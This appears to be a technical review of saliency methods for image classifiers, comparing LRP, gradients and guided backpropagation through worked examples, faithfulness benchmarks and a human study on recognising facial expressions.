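
### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input in ReLU networks

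*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) notes that LRP does not use gradients. This is true of the procedure, but Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that in a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient×input if the denominator of the LRP rule includes the bias.

For each neuron k, let z_k be its total input including the bias, a_k its activation, and g_k the derivative of the network's output with respect to a_k. The proof shows that every neuron's relevance R_k equals a_k·g_k.

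At the output this is true by definition, since the relevance there is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for one layer. Putting a_k·g_k into the LRP-0 rule gives the relevance of a neuron j in the layer below:

```
R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / z_k ) · a_k g_k
    = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · ( a_k / z_k ) · g_k
```

If neuron k is active, a_k equals z_k, so the ratio a_k / z_k is 1. If it is inactive, a_k is 0 and so is the ratio. In both cases, the ratio equals the slope of the ReLU. The sum is therefore the chain rule for g_j, the slope of the output with respect to a_j, and R_j = a_j·g_j. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the slope of the output with respect to that pixel.

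In the small network, the relevance of neurons h1 and h2 equals activation times slope. Neuron h2 has an activation of 3 and a slope of 2, so its relevance is 6, and h1 has an activation of 1 and a slope of −1, so its relevance is −1.

Because of this identity, LRP-0 shares the gradient's weaknesses. For example, an inactive neuron passes nothing back, even if its inactivity affects the output. Take f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The ReLU is inactive, so both methods give x a score of 0. But setting x to 0 would activate the ReLU and lower the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT for such cases, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input. With x = 0 as the reference, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 1.

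### Rules and layers that break the identity

LRP no longer equals gradient×input if its denominator leaves out the bias. With the earlier bias of 1, h2 would have a relevance of 8. Including the bias in the denominator gives x1 and x2 relevances of 2 and 4, the same as gradient×input. Without it, they receive 2.67 and 5.33.

LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and the special rules for the first layer also break the equivalence with gradient×input, because they change how a neuron's relevance is divided. LRP-ε comes close to gradient×input only when ε is very small. Composites usually contain several of these rules, so their maps are not equivalent to gradient×input.

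Other activation functions can break the identity too. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-ε, with a negligible ε, uses the ratio a_k / z_k where the gradient uses the slope of the activation function. For a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, this ratio can become very large. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid's output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. In their tests on handwritten digits, LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

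Layers that multiply two signals, such as the gates in some recurrent networks, need a separate LRP rule. If f = a·b, gradient×input gives each factor a score of a·b, so the scores add up to twice the output. Max-pooling causes no difference between LRP and gradient×input, because both send everything back to the position with the largest value. A final sigmoid or softmax also causes no difference if both methods start from the value before it.

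### Comparing the scores

The table gives the scores for the small network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where the output is 5. Integrated Gradients and SHAP use zero as the baseline.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| DeconvNet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient×input | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
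| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 |
| LRP, α1β0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| LRP, α2β1 | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| LRP composite (LRP-0, then α1β0) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| SHAP | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

None of the attribution methods in the table gives the scores in the last row, (1, 6). Methods whose scores add up to the output can't give them, because 1 and 6 add up to 7, which isn't the output.

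The extra 2 comes from an interaction between the inputs. With x2 at zero, x1 produces an output of −1, and with x1 at zero, x2 produces 4. Together they produce 5, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, because x2 reduces h1. Removing either input also removes this joint effect, so the last row counts it twice. SHAP splits it equally between the inputs. The gradient and guided backpropagation scores don't have to add up to a particular total, but they use only the slopes at the current input, which don't reflect that h1 switches off when x1 falls below 2/3.

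Even (1, 6) would not describe the network fully, since adding the two scores predicts a drop of 7 when both inputs are removed and the actual drop is 5. A single score per input cannot capture interactions between inputs. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied, including gradient×input, LRP-ε and occlusion, can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs.

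### Signs and sums

Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against reading a negative gradient, such as the −1 for x1, as a negative contribution. They showed that the sign of an Integrated Gradients attribution can depend on how far the integration path extends. Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested on Inception V3, a large image classifier, were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. These methods included LRP-ε.

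The sums of the gradient and guided backpropagation scores have no useful meaning, because each score is a rate of change, not an amount. Gradient×input scores are amounts, and they add up to the output in any ReLU network without biases, as they do in the small network, although Sarpong and Commey state that this happens only if the model is linear.

### The chosen class

To see how the maps depend on the class, suppose the small network has a second class with the logit h2 − 2·h1, which is 1 for the same input. The gradient changes from (−1, 3) to (−5, 3), and LRP-0 from (−1, 6) to (−5, 6). Guided backpropagation changes from (2, 2) to (1, 1), but the two maps look the same once the display scales each to full brightness. The α1β0 scores also shrink without changing their proportions. Guided backpropagation and the α1β0 rule both discard the negative signal through h1, which separates the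 two classes.

Ordinary gradients can also have this problem in real networks. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong et al., 2020) cites earlier evidence that gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps all tend to change little from one class to another. The paper's own experiments suggest that this happens because the learned features closer to the input are less specific to any class.

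A map can also respond to the class without showing why the network preferred it. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) criticises LRP for considering only the target class. In the example, LRP-0 gives x2 a score of 6 for both classes, but x2 doesn't help the network choose between them. Setting it to 0 lowers both logits by 6 and leaves their difference at 4. Applying gradient×input to the difference between the logits gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 0. For networks that end in a softmax, Shrikumar and colleagues similarly recommend subtracting each neuron's average weight across the classes.

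### Computing cost

The three methods take about the same time to run, since each needs about one forward and one backward pass, but LRP usually takes more work to set up. An LRP user has to choose a rule for each layer, whereas standard software computes gradients automatically and guided backpropagation requires a change only at the ReLUs. LRP-ε is an exception in networks without multiplicative layers. Ancona and colleagues implemented it in a few lines of code by replacing the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.

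## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

Nobody can tell by looking at a map whether it reflects the model, so researchers have devised tests that need no human subjects. Some tests alter the image, some alter the network, and others use a task designed so that researchers know the relevant pixels in advance. The results conflict, most of all for guided backpropagation.

### Replacing the highest-scored regions

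If a map is faithful, destroying the pixels it ranks highest should lower the class score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues turned this idea into a test called region perturbation in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their scores on the map. They replaced the top square with random colours, recorded the classifier's score for the class it had originally predicted, and went on to the next square. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7 percent of the image.

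A map's result is the average drop in the class score over all the steps:

```
AOPC = average over images of  1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} ( f(x_0) − f(x_k) )
```

Here x_0 is the original image, x_k is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and f is the class score. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the score starts at 10 and the first two replacements bring it to 6 and then 5, the drops are 0, 4 and 5, and their average is 3. If the replacements instead bring it to 9 and then 5, the average is 2. A map therefore scores highest when it ranks the most important squares first.

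Samek and colleagues compared LRP, DeconvNet and gradient maps on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: SUN397, MIT Places and ImageNet. LRP produced the largest drops on all three, and DeconvNet came second. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-α2β1. The team included LRP's developers. They did not test guided backpropagation.

Replacing a square with random colours is a large change, which put gradient maps at a disadvantage. On SUN397, they did worse than a random ordering of the squares. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less reliable for photographs from another dataset. LRP's maps also compressed into smaller files (an average JPEG of 13 kilobytes on ImageNet, against 22 for the gradient), which means they were less noisy, but not necessarily more faithful.

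### What to put in place of the removed pixels

No training photograph contains squares of random colours, so the class score may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data rather than because the square held evidence for the class. For example, a randomly coloured square on a plain sky adds edges.

One remedy is to retrain the network. In the Remove and Retrain test, researchers replace the top-ranked pixels of every training image with an average colour, train a new network on the result, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recounts that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on this test. But the maps explained the original network, and the new one can learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

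*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) kept the original network and made a gentler change to the photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scored squares with the same squares from a blurred copy. This removes texture but keeps the colours. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. The gradient's poor result therefore doesn't depend on filling the squares with random colours.

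Still, the choice of replacement can change how methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows this for two common versions of the test: deletion, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, and insertion, which adds them first to an empty image. Painting pixels black, for instance, barely changes a dark region but wipes out a bright one, so it favours maps that highlight bright objects.

Testing a map by removing pixels can also give different results from testing it by keeping them. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the drop after removing the top features from the drop after removing everything else. If either ear is enough for a classifier to recognise a fox, removing one ear doesn't change the prediction, but keeping only that ear is enough to preserve it. They also list a faithfulness measure that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Methods designed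 to have this property pass automatically, so the measure is useless for comparing LRP with the gradient.

### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the network instead of the image. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computed a new map at each stage. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned, because randomising the weights destroys it.

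Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not change in any network or dataset that Adebayo and colleagues tried. The outline of a bird remained visible in the gradient×input and Integrated Gradients maps after several stages, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, but the gradient×input result applies to LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

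In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. These networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the training images but were no more accurate than chance on new ones. Their guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive, and a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, and found that guided backpropagation maps were among the most similar to it.

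Guided backpropagation maps depend on the model's early layers but hardly on the layers that decide between classes, so the claim that the maps never change was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. In their own experiment, the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

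### Why guided backpropagation resembles the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

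Guided backpropagation produces a copy of the input because it adds up the active filters using only positive signals. For example, a patch of two pixels might have values (1, 0), and four filters might have weights (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only the first two filters are active on this patch, because the other two give negative totals. The active filters add up to (2, 0), which has the same proportions as the patch. With many random filters, everything that doesn't match the patch cancels out, and a copy of the patch remains. The gradient also uses negative signals, so the copy cancels out too, leaving noise.

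The reconstruction works because the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough for a close copy. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

After training, the map reconstructs only part of the image. Filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges, so smooth areas disappear, and later convolutional layers remove further patches. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the fully connected layers random, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as the one from the fully trained network.

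They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Gradient maps differed far more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

For a trained network, guided backpropagation shows which parts of the image get through the learned filters, and a decision can depend only on those parts. Nie and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the method is unrelated to the network's decisions. But the map can't show which of those parts favoured "panda" over "busby". People could still name the animal from its outline in the map, so the method may rank higher with them than in machine tests.

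### Why rules that use only positive contributions lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a similar problem in several versions of LRP. Under α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in non-negative shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40 percent to the second. The second neuron passes them 30 and 70 percent, respectively. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up from each starting neuron.

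| Layers down | Started at the first neuron | Started at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.57 |

After five layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. In a classifier, the chosen class determines the starting point, so information about the class is lost on the way down. The upper layers can do little more than scale the whole map up or down, and normalising the map for display removes even that effect.

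Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and −50 percent to the other, the difference between the two starting points would double with every layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under conditions that fully connected layers meet, a long chain of layers with non-negative shares converges to a single pattern. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image because each neuron passes relevance only to a small area.

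To measure the effect, they placed random relevance scores at an upper layer, passed them down, and repeated this with different random scores. They computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when the results differ only in scale. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the results converged for the α1β0, α2β1 and composite versions of LRP, but not for LRP-0 or DeepLIFT. With α1β0, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network of six layers. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

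| LRP rule | Does the map converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No, because it equals gradient×input |
| α1β0 throughout | Yes, as the proof predicts |
| α2β1 throughout | Yes, despite some negative shares |
| α5β4 throughout | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of LRP-0 and αβ, VGG-16 | Only in the convolutional layers |
| Composite of LRP-0 and αβ, ResNet-50 | Yes |

Composites therefore solve only part of the problem. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers use LRP-0 and preserve information about the class, so the class can affect which areas of the map are bright. The lower layers use αβ, so the class can't change which details stand out within an area. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and nearly everything below the output uses αβ. Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-γ, but it approaches α1β0 as γ grows, so large values should have the same effect.

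The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose backward pass includes negative weights and an extra ReLU. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation that covers both methods under milder assumptions.

### The case against the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, replied to these criticisms. They noted that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the model's weights but beat gradient methods on tests that blur parts of the image. They argued that the randomisation test is at fault for this contradiction, for two reasons.

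The test favours noisy maps. It usually compares maps by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and a lower SSIM counts as a better result. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of unrelated random noise get close to the lowest possible value, so a program that drew new noise each time without using the network would pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this flaw.

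A randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of neurons both push a randomised neuron upward, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the less active group contributes more is only about 3 percent, by a theorem in the paper. Skip connections carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.

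They accept that a map should change if the network's behaviour changes, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. This is a good argument against preferring the gradient for its lower SSIM, but not against the convergence argument. The cat and dog maps came from a trained network with intact weights, and noise can't explain why they were nearly identical.

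The CLEVR-XAI paper offers a better defence. Maps for different classes might be similar and still be accurate, because an image classifier detects the features of every class in much the same way until its last layer. But the last layer is where the network scores "husky" above "wolf", and a user who wants to know why needs a map that reflects that difference.

### Repairs to the test

Binder and colleagues propose refining the test by comparing maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, and by excluding the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They concede that both refinements are hard to define formally or depend on the type of network, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up could be more informative, since it removes the strong activations that keep the maps similar.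 *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes both top-down and bottom-up randomisation as standard versions of the test.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changes the task instead. Its images contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, another learns to name the shape, and a third has random weights. A faithful map should highlight a different object for each trained network. Both gradient and guided backpropagation maps did this, and the paper concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer either method. This result is compatible with the reconstruction theory, because each network can learn filters that remove the object irrelevant to its task. The result also doesn't show that guided backpropagation can separate two classes within one network.

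### A benchmark with known relevant objects

The 2020 benchmark CLEVR-XAI tests maps without altering the image or the network. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A network needs to use the part of the image showing the sphere to answer this, so a faithful map should highlight the sphere and not the other objects. The network in the experiment answered 98.2 percent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

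The table gives three results for these questions. "Target mass" is the share of a map's total score that falls on the object in question, and "object mass" is the share that falls on any object. "Target rank" is the fraction of the highest-scored pixels that lie on the object in question, using as many pixels as that object covers (the top 500 for a 500-pixel object).

| Method | Target mass | Target rank | Object mass |
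|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 with z^B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α1β0 throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP did best on the target, and guided backpropagation did better than the gradient. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test but did worst here on both target measures, so a map that is sensitive to the weights won't necessarily highlight the right object.

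Guided backpropagation put 58 percent of its score on the target and 14 percent on all the other objects. A copy of the image's edges would have spread the score over all the objects, so in this network, at least, guided backpropagation did more than reconstruct the picture.

The α1β0 result is compatible with convergence, even though it looks like evidence against it. The question changes the activations in the network's upper layers, and α1β0 uses those activations to divide relevance among the regions of the image. The map can therefore follow the question even if it would look the same for every possible answer. The benchmark uses maps only for the answer the network gave, so it doesn't test whether a map for "metal" differs from one for "rubber".

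The scores also overstate how well the methods would work for a user who has no benchmark for choosing a version. For each method, the researchers tried several versions and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result on this same benchmark. The best target mass usually came from squared pixel scores, which give extra weight to the brightest pixels. The choice of version mattered a great deal. Using LRP-ε throughout the network gave very bad results, and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black baseline. The order of the methods can also change with object size. For large objects, the gradient's target mass rose to 0.82, above guided backpropagation's 0.76, though guided backpropagation still led on target rank.

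### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

LRP has continued to do well in newer tests of image classifiers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared maps after a procedure that keeps only pixels whose importance is guaranteed to survive small changes to the image. On ResNet-18, the class probability fell fastest when the pixels ranked highest by LRP or RISE were removed. RISE scores pixels by masking random parts of the image and needs only the network's outputs. Removing Grad-CAM's top pixels caused the smallest drop. LRP and RISE also offered the best balance of robustness, faithfulness and ability to locate the right object. These results may not hold for ordinary LRP maps, which don't go through this procedure.

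The plain gradient is a weak baseline. In a 2026 comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, the highest-scored pixel fell on the object 56 percent of the time for the plain gradient and 79 percent for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image. A study that compares LRP only with the plain gradient therefore overstates LRP's advantage over gradient methods in general.

Results for transformers vary. LRP was the most faithful method in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), but that paper chose LRP's rules with the same test it used to measure faithfulness. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a version of LRP for attention layers did worse than a newer method.

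## The direct comparison on facial expressions

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared the gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation in a single experiment on people. Participants tried to recognise facial expressions from the highest-scored pixels of each photograph. They did best with guided backpropagation, and slightly better with LRP than with the gradient. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), a shorter workshop version by the same two researchers, describes the same experiment with the same number of participants, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence for the ranking.

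### Faces, masks and answers

The photographs came from the extended Cohn-Kanade collection (CK+), which has faces in seven categories of expression. Biessmann and Refiano used only five angry faces and five happy ones. They chose expressions over everyday objects because a map of an ordinary photograph can look good just by highlighting the object. A close-up of a face has no separate object to find, so the classifier has to detect a pattern in the face itself.

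The classifier came from EmoPy, an open-source toolkit for recognising emotions. For each of the ten faces, Biessmann and Refiano computed one map per method and ranked the pixels by score. From each map they made ten versions of the face, showing the top 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and 60 percent of the pixels. Each version showed roughly a third more pixels than the one before, because people perceive a change in a stimulus relative to its strength (the Weber–Fechner law).

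Each of the 62 participants judged all 300 images (ten faces, three methods and ten versions per method). They worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and earned 11 dollars an hour. The experiment was meant to take about ten minutes, or two seconds per image. For each image, participants clicked one of three buttons below it, labeled "anger", "happiness" and "I don't know". Each series showed the ten versions of one face under one method, from the fewest pixels to the most, and the thirty series appeared in random order.

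This design avoids a problem in the study by Kares and colleagues, who displayed each method's maps in a different style. Biessmann and Refiano's masks depend only on the order of the scores, so a colour scale can't favour one method. The masks for all three methods also reveal the same number of pixels at each step.

### The versions of the three methods

Biessmann and Refiano ran the methods with the default settings of iNNvestigate, a software library introduced in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) to make such comparisons easier. For LRP, they chose the library's sequential_preset_a, a composite that uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) gives example code for the same combination, and iNNvestigate's documentation gives 0.1 as the default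 value of ε.

The preset therefore includes negative contributions only in the layers near the output. Only a separate variant in the library applies the flat rule to the first layer. Without a special first-layer rule, a black pixel gets no relevance if the network receives black as 0. In a face, the darkest pixels include the pupils, eyebrows and the gap between open lips. LRP may have ranked these low even if the classifier relied on them.

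LRP came second on the faces using one preset composite, and another might have done better or worse. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied LRP to a network that recognizes emotions from brain recordings. They tried preset A but reported only preset B, which uses α2β1, because it gave stronger results on their data.

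The gradient's last place may also depend on a software setting. iNNvestigate keeps the signs of gradient scores by default, whereas Simonyan and colleagues dropped them in their original maps. If the signs stay, a pixel with a slope of −5 ranks below one with a slope of 0.1, although a small change to the first pixel would affect the output fifty times as much. Biessmann and Refiano don't say whether they removed the signs before ranking the pixels. If they didn't, their masks hid some of the pixels to which the classifier was most sensitive.

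### What people recognised

The three methods differed most when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. At 60 percent, the only level tested above 45 percent, the differences had disappeared and participants recognised the expressions reliably with every method.

With few pixels visible, participants usually declined to name an expression. With 6 percent visible, the paper reports 663 "annotators" who named an expression and 1,197 who chose "I don't know". These must be responses, not people, because 62 participants each judged 30 images at that step, and the two numbers add up to the resulting 1,860 responses. About 36 percent of the responses named an expression. Between 6 and 15 percent, participants named an expression almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with the gradient. They answered "I don't know" most often with the gradient at every step up to 45 percent.

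Accuracy fell as low as 20 percent at the smallest steps. A participant who guessed between anger and happiness every time would be right about half the time, so the accuracy figures almost certainly count "I don't know" as a failure. They therefore combine how often people were willing to answer with how often their answers were right. The following invented numbers show how much this can matter:

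| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 100 |
| "I don't know" | 70 | 40 |
| Right answers | 24 | 48 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 12 |
| Accuracy over all responses | 24% | 48% |
| Accuracy when people named an expression | 80% | 80% |

In this example, guided backpropagation doubles the accuracy, although the answers people give are no more likely to be right. The same may have happened in the real experiment, or people may also have been right more often when they answered. Biessmann and Refiano don't report the two effects separately, so the higher accuracy and the lower rate of "I don't know" are not independent findings. Encouraging people to answer is still a benefit if most of the answers are right.

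Reaction times are harder to interpret. They were short when few pixels were visible, peaked when around 15 percent were visible and then fell. Biessmann and Refiano attribute the peak to the mental effort of interpreting the image. By their own account, participants answered quickly at first because they saw that they couldn't tell, and quickly at the end because they kept clicking the label they had already chosen. A fast response could therefore mean that the image was easy, that it was impossible to judge, or that the participant had stopped looking. The paper doesn't rank the methods by speed.

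### The classifier on the same masked faces

Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked images to the classifier to see whether an automated test would rank the methods as people did. No method consistently gave the highest accuracy, though the gradient did best at some steps. The classifier was most accurate with about 30 percent of the pixels visible, when it did better than on complete photographs, and its accuracy then varied without a clear trend.

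For a closer comparison, the researchers ranked the three methods separately for each face and each step. They based the human ranking on participants' average accuracy and the automated ranking on cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier gives the correct expression less probability. Averaged over the faces, guided backpropagation ranked first in the human ranking, LRP second and the gradient last. The automated ranks showed no significant difference at most steps, though guided backpropagation had some advantage at the 19 and 26 percent steps.

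Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automated measures don't capture what makes an explanation useful to people. The workshop version's title includes the claim that automated and human-based measures "Are Not Correlated", but the paper compares average ranks and gives no correlation coefficient.

The classifier was too inaccurate for this to be a fair test of automated measures. Its average F1 score, which combines how many faces of each kind it found with how often its labels were right, was 0.59. The detailed scores imply that it correctly labeled 67 of the 114 angry and happy faces in CK+, or 59 percent. Answering "happiness" every time would have been right for 69 faces. Random labels would show a relationship with the real expressions at least this strong, in either direction, about 15 percent of the time. It's therefore unclear whether the network could tell the two expressions apart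 at all.

Biessmann and Refiano call this performance competitive with the state of the art, but student projects at Stanford had already done far better. In *Real-time Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions*, Quinn, Reis and Sivesind (2017) report 99.5 percent accuracy on CK+. Gilligan and Akis report more than 97 percent for networks trained on CK+ and other faces, but say these networks did less well on live images. According to the software company Thoughtworks, CK+ was one of two public collections available to EmoPy's developers.

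The automated test also penalises faithful maps when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a smiling face "anger" because of a shadow on the forehead. A faithful map ranks the shadow first, and the classifier should still output "anger" when shown little else. Biessmann and Refiano's test counts that as a failure because it checks the output against the true expression. Samek and colleagues avoided this in their region perturbation test by tracking the score of the class the network had originally predicted. The choice matters a great deal in Biessmann and Refiano's test because the classifier mislabels about four faces in ten.

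The comparison between people and the classifier has a similar flaw. Biessmann and Refiano report that people did worse than the classifier with 6 percent of the pixels and better with more than 45 percent. But at 6 percent, most of the human responses were "I don't know", an answer the classifier couldn't give, so random guessing would also have scored higher than the participants.

### Why image recovery could put guided backpropagation first

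Biessmann and Refiano base their experiment on the assumptions that a good explanation gives people an intuitive understanding of a prediction and that this understanding leads to fast and accurate decisions. Even if both are true, fast and accurate decisions can have other causes. Participants judged the expression on a face, which they could do well without understanding anything about the classifier. The question below each image was about the face, and the interface described in the paper never displayed a prediction.

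A person could also succeed at this task without being able to predict the classifier. Someone who named the expression correctly for all 114 faces would agree with the classifier on only 67 of them.

Guided backpropagation has an advantage in such a task because it partly recovers the photograph, especially its edges. People read anger and happiness largely from edges, such as the curve of the mouth, the angle of the eyebrows and the creases around the eyes. If a mask shows 15 percent of a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, the 1,500 visible pixels could form lines three pixels thick with a total length of 500 pixels, enough to trace the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. If the same pixels were scattered at random, they would show only about 15 percent of each outline. A scattered gradient map would produce an image closer to the second one, whatever the classifier depended on.

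This would also explain why the methods differed most at intermediate steps. Even a good selection of 5 percent of the pixels leaves large gaps in the outlines, while at 60 percent most of the face is visible even if the pixels are poorly chosen.

The classifier's low accuracy makes image recovery a more likely explanation. Guided backpropagation maps depend mainly on the early layers, whose filters can respond to edges even if the network can't use those edges to recognise an expression. The gradient and LRP's ε rule depend more on the upper layers, which in this classifier barely separated anger from happiness. Biessmann and Refiano point out that all three methods used the same classifier, but a poor classifier can still harm some methods more than others, because a map that accurately reflects its workings may be hard for people to interpret.

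iNNvestigate itself treats the three methods as different kinds of tool. iNNvestigate's overview files the gradient under "function", guided backpropagation under "signal" and LRP under "attribution". As Alber explains, a signal method tries to reproduce the pattern in the input to which a neuron responds, whereas an attribution method divides the output among the inputs. Recognising a face from a few pixels is close to what a signal method is for. Alber and colleagues avoid the words "explaining" and "interpreting" for the library's methods, because the methods have different objectives, and they leave the interpretation to the user.

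Guided backpropagation found the relevant objects better than the gradient did in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, and it may also have found the relevant parts of the face better. That could explain why it beat the gradient with people, even if image recovery didn't help. Its lead over LRP is harder to explain this way, because LRP did much better than guided backpropagation on CLEVR-XAI. The reversal could have other causes, since the benchmark used a different network and many versions of each method, but it is what one would expect if people benefit from seeing outlines.

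### Controls that could settle the question

The experiment lacked two controls that a revealed-pixel task needs, a mask of randomly chosen pixels and a mask made by an edge detector. If people recognised the expression as well from random pixels as from those the gradient ranked highest, the gradient's ranking would not have helped them.

The random control would have been easy to add, since iNNvestigate has an option that returns random noise instead of a map. Another option returns the photograph itself, and using that as the map would have revealed the brightest pixels first. Each extra control would have added 100 images per participant, or a little over three minutes at the planned pace.

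A third control would use guided backpropagation on the same network with random weights. If people recognised expressions almost as well from those masks, little of their success would come from what the network had learned. This would be a weight randomisation test done with people, which avoids the difficulty of choosing a mathematical measure of how similar two maps are.

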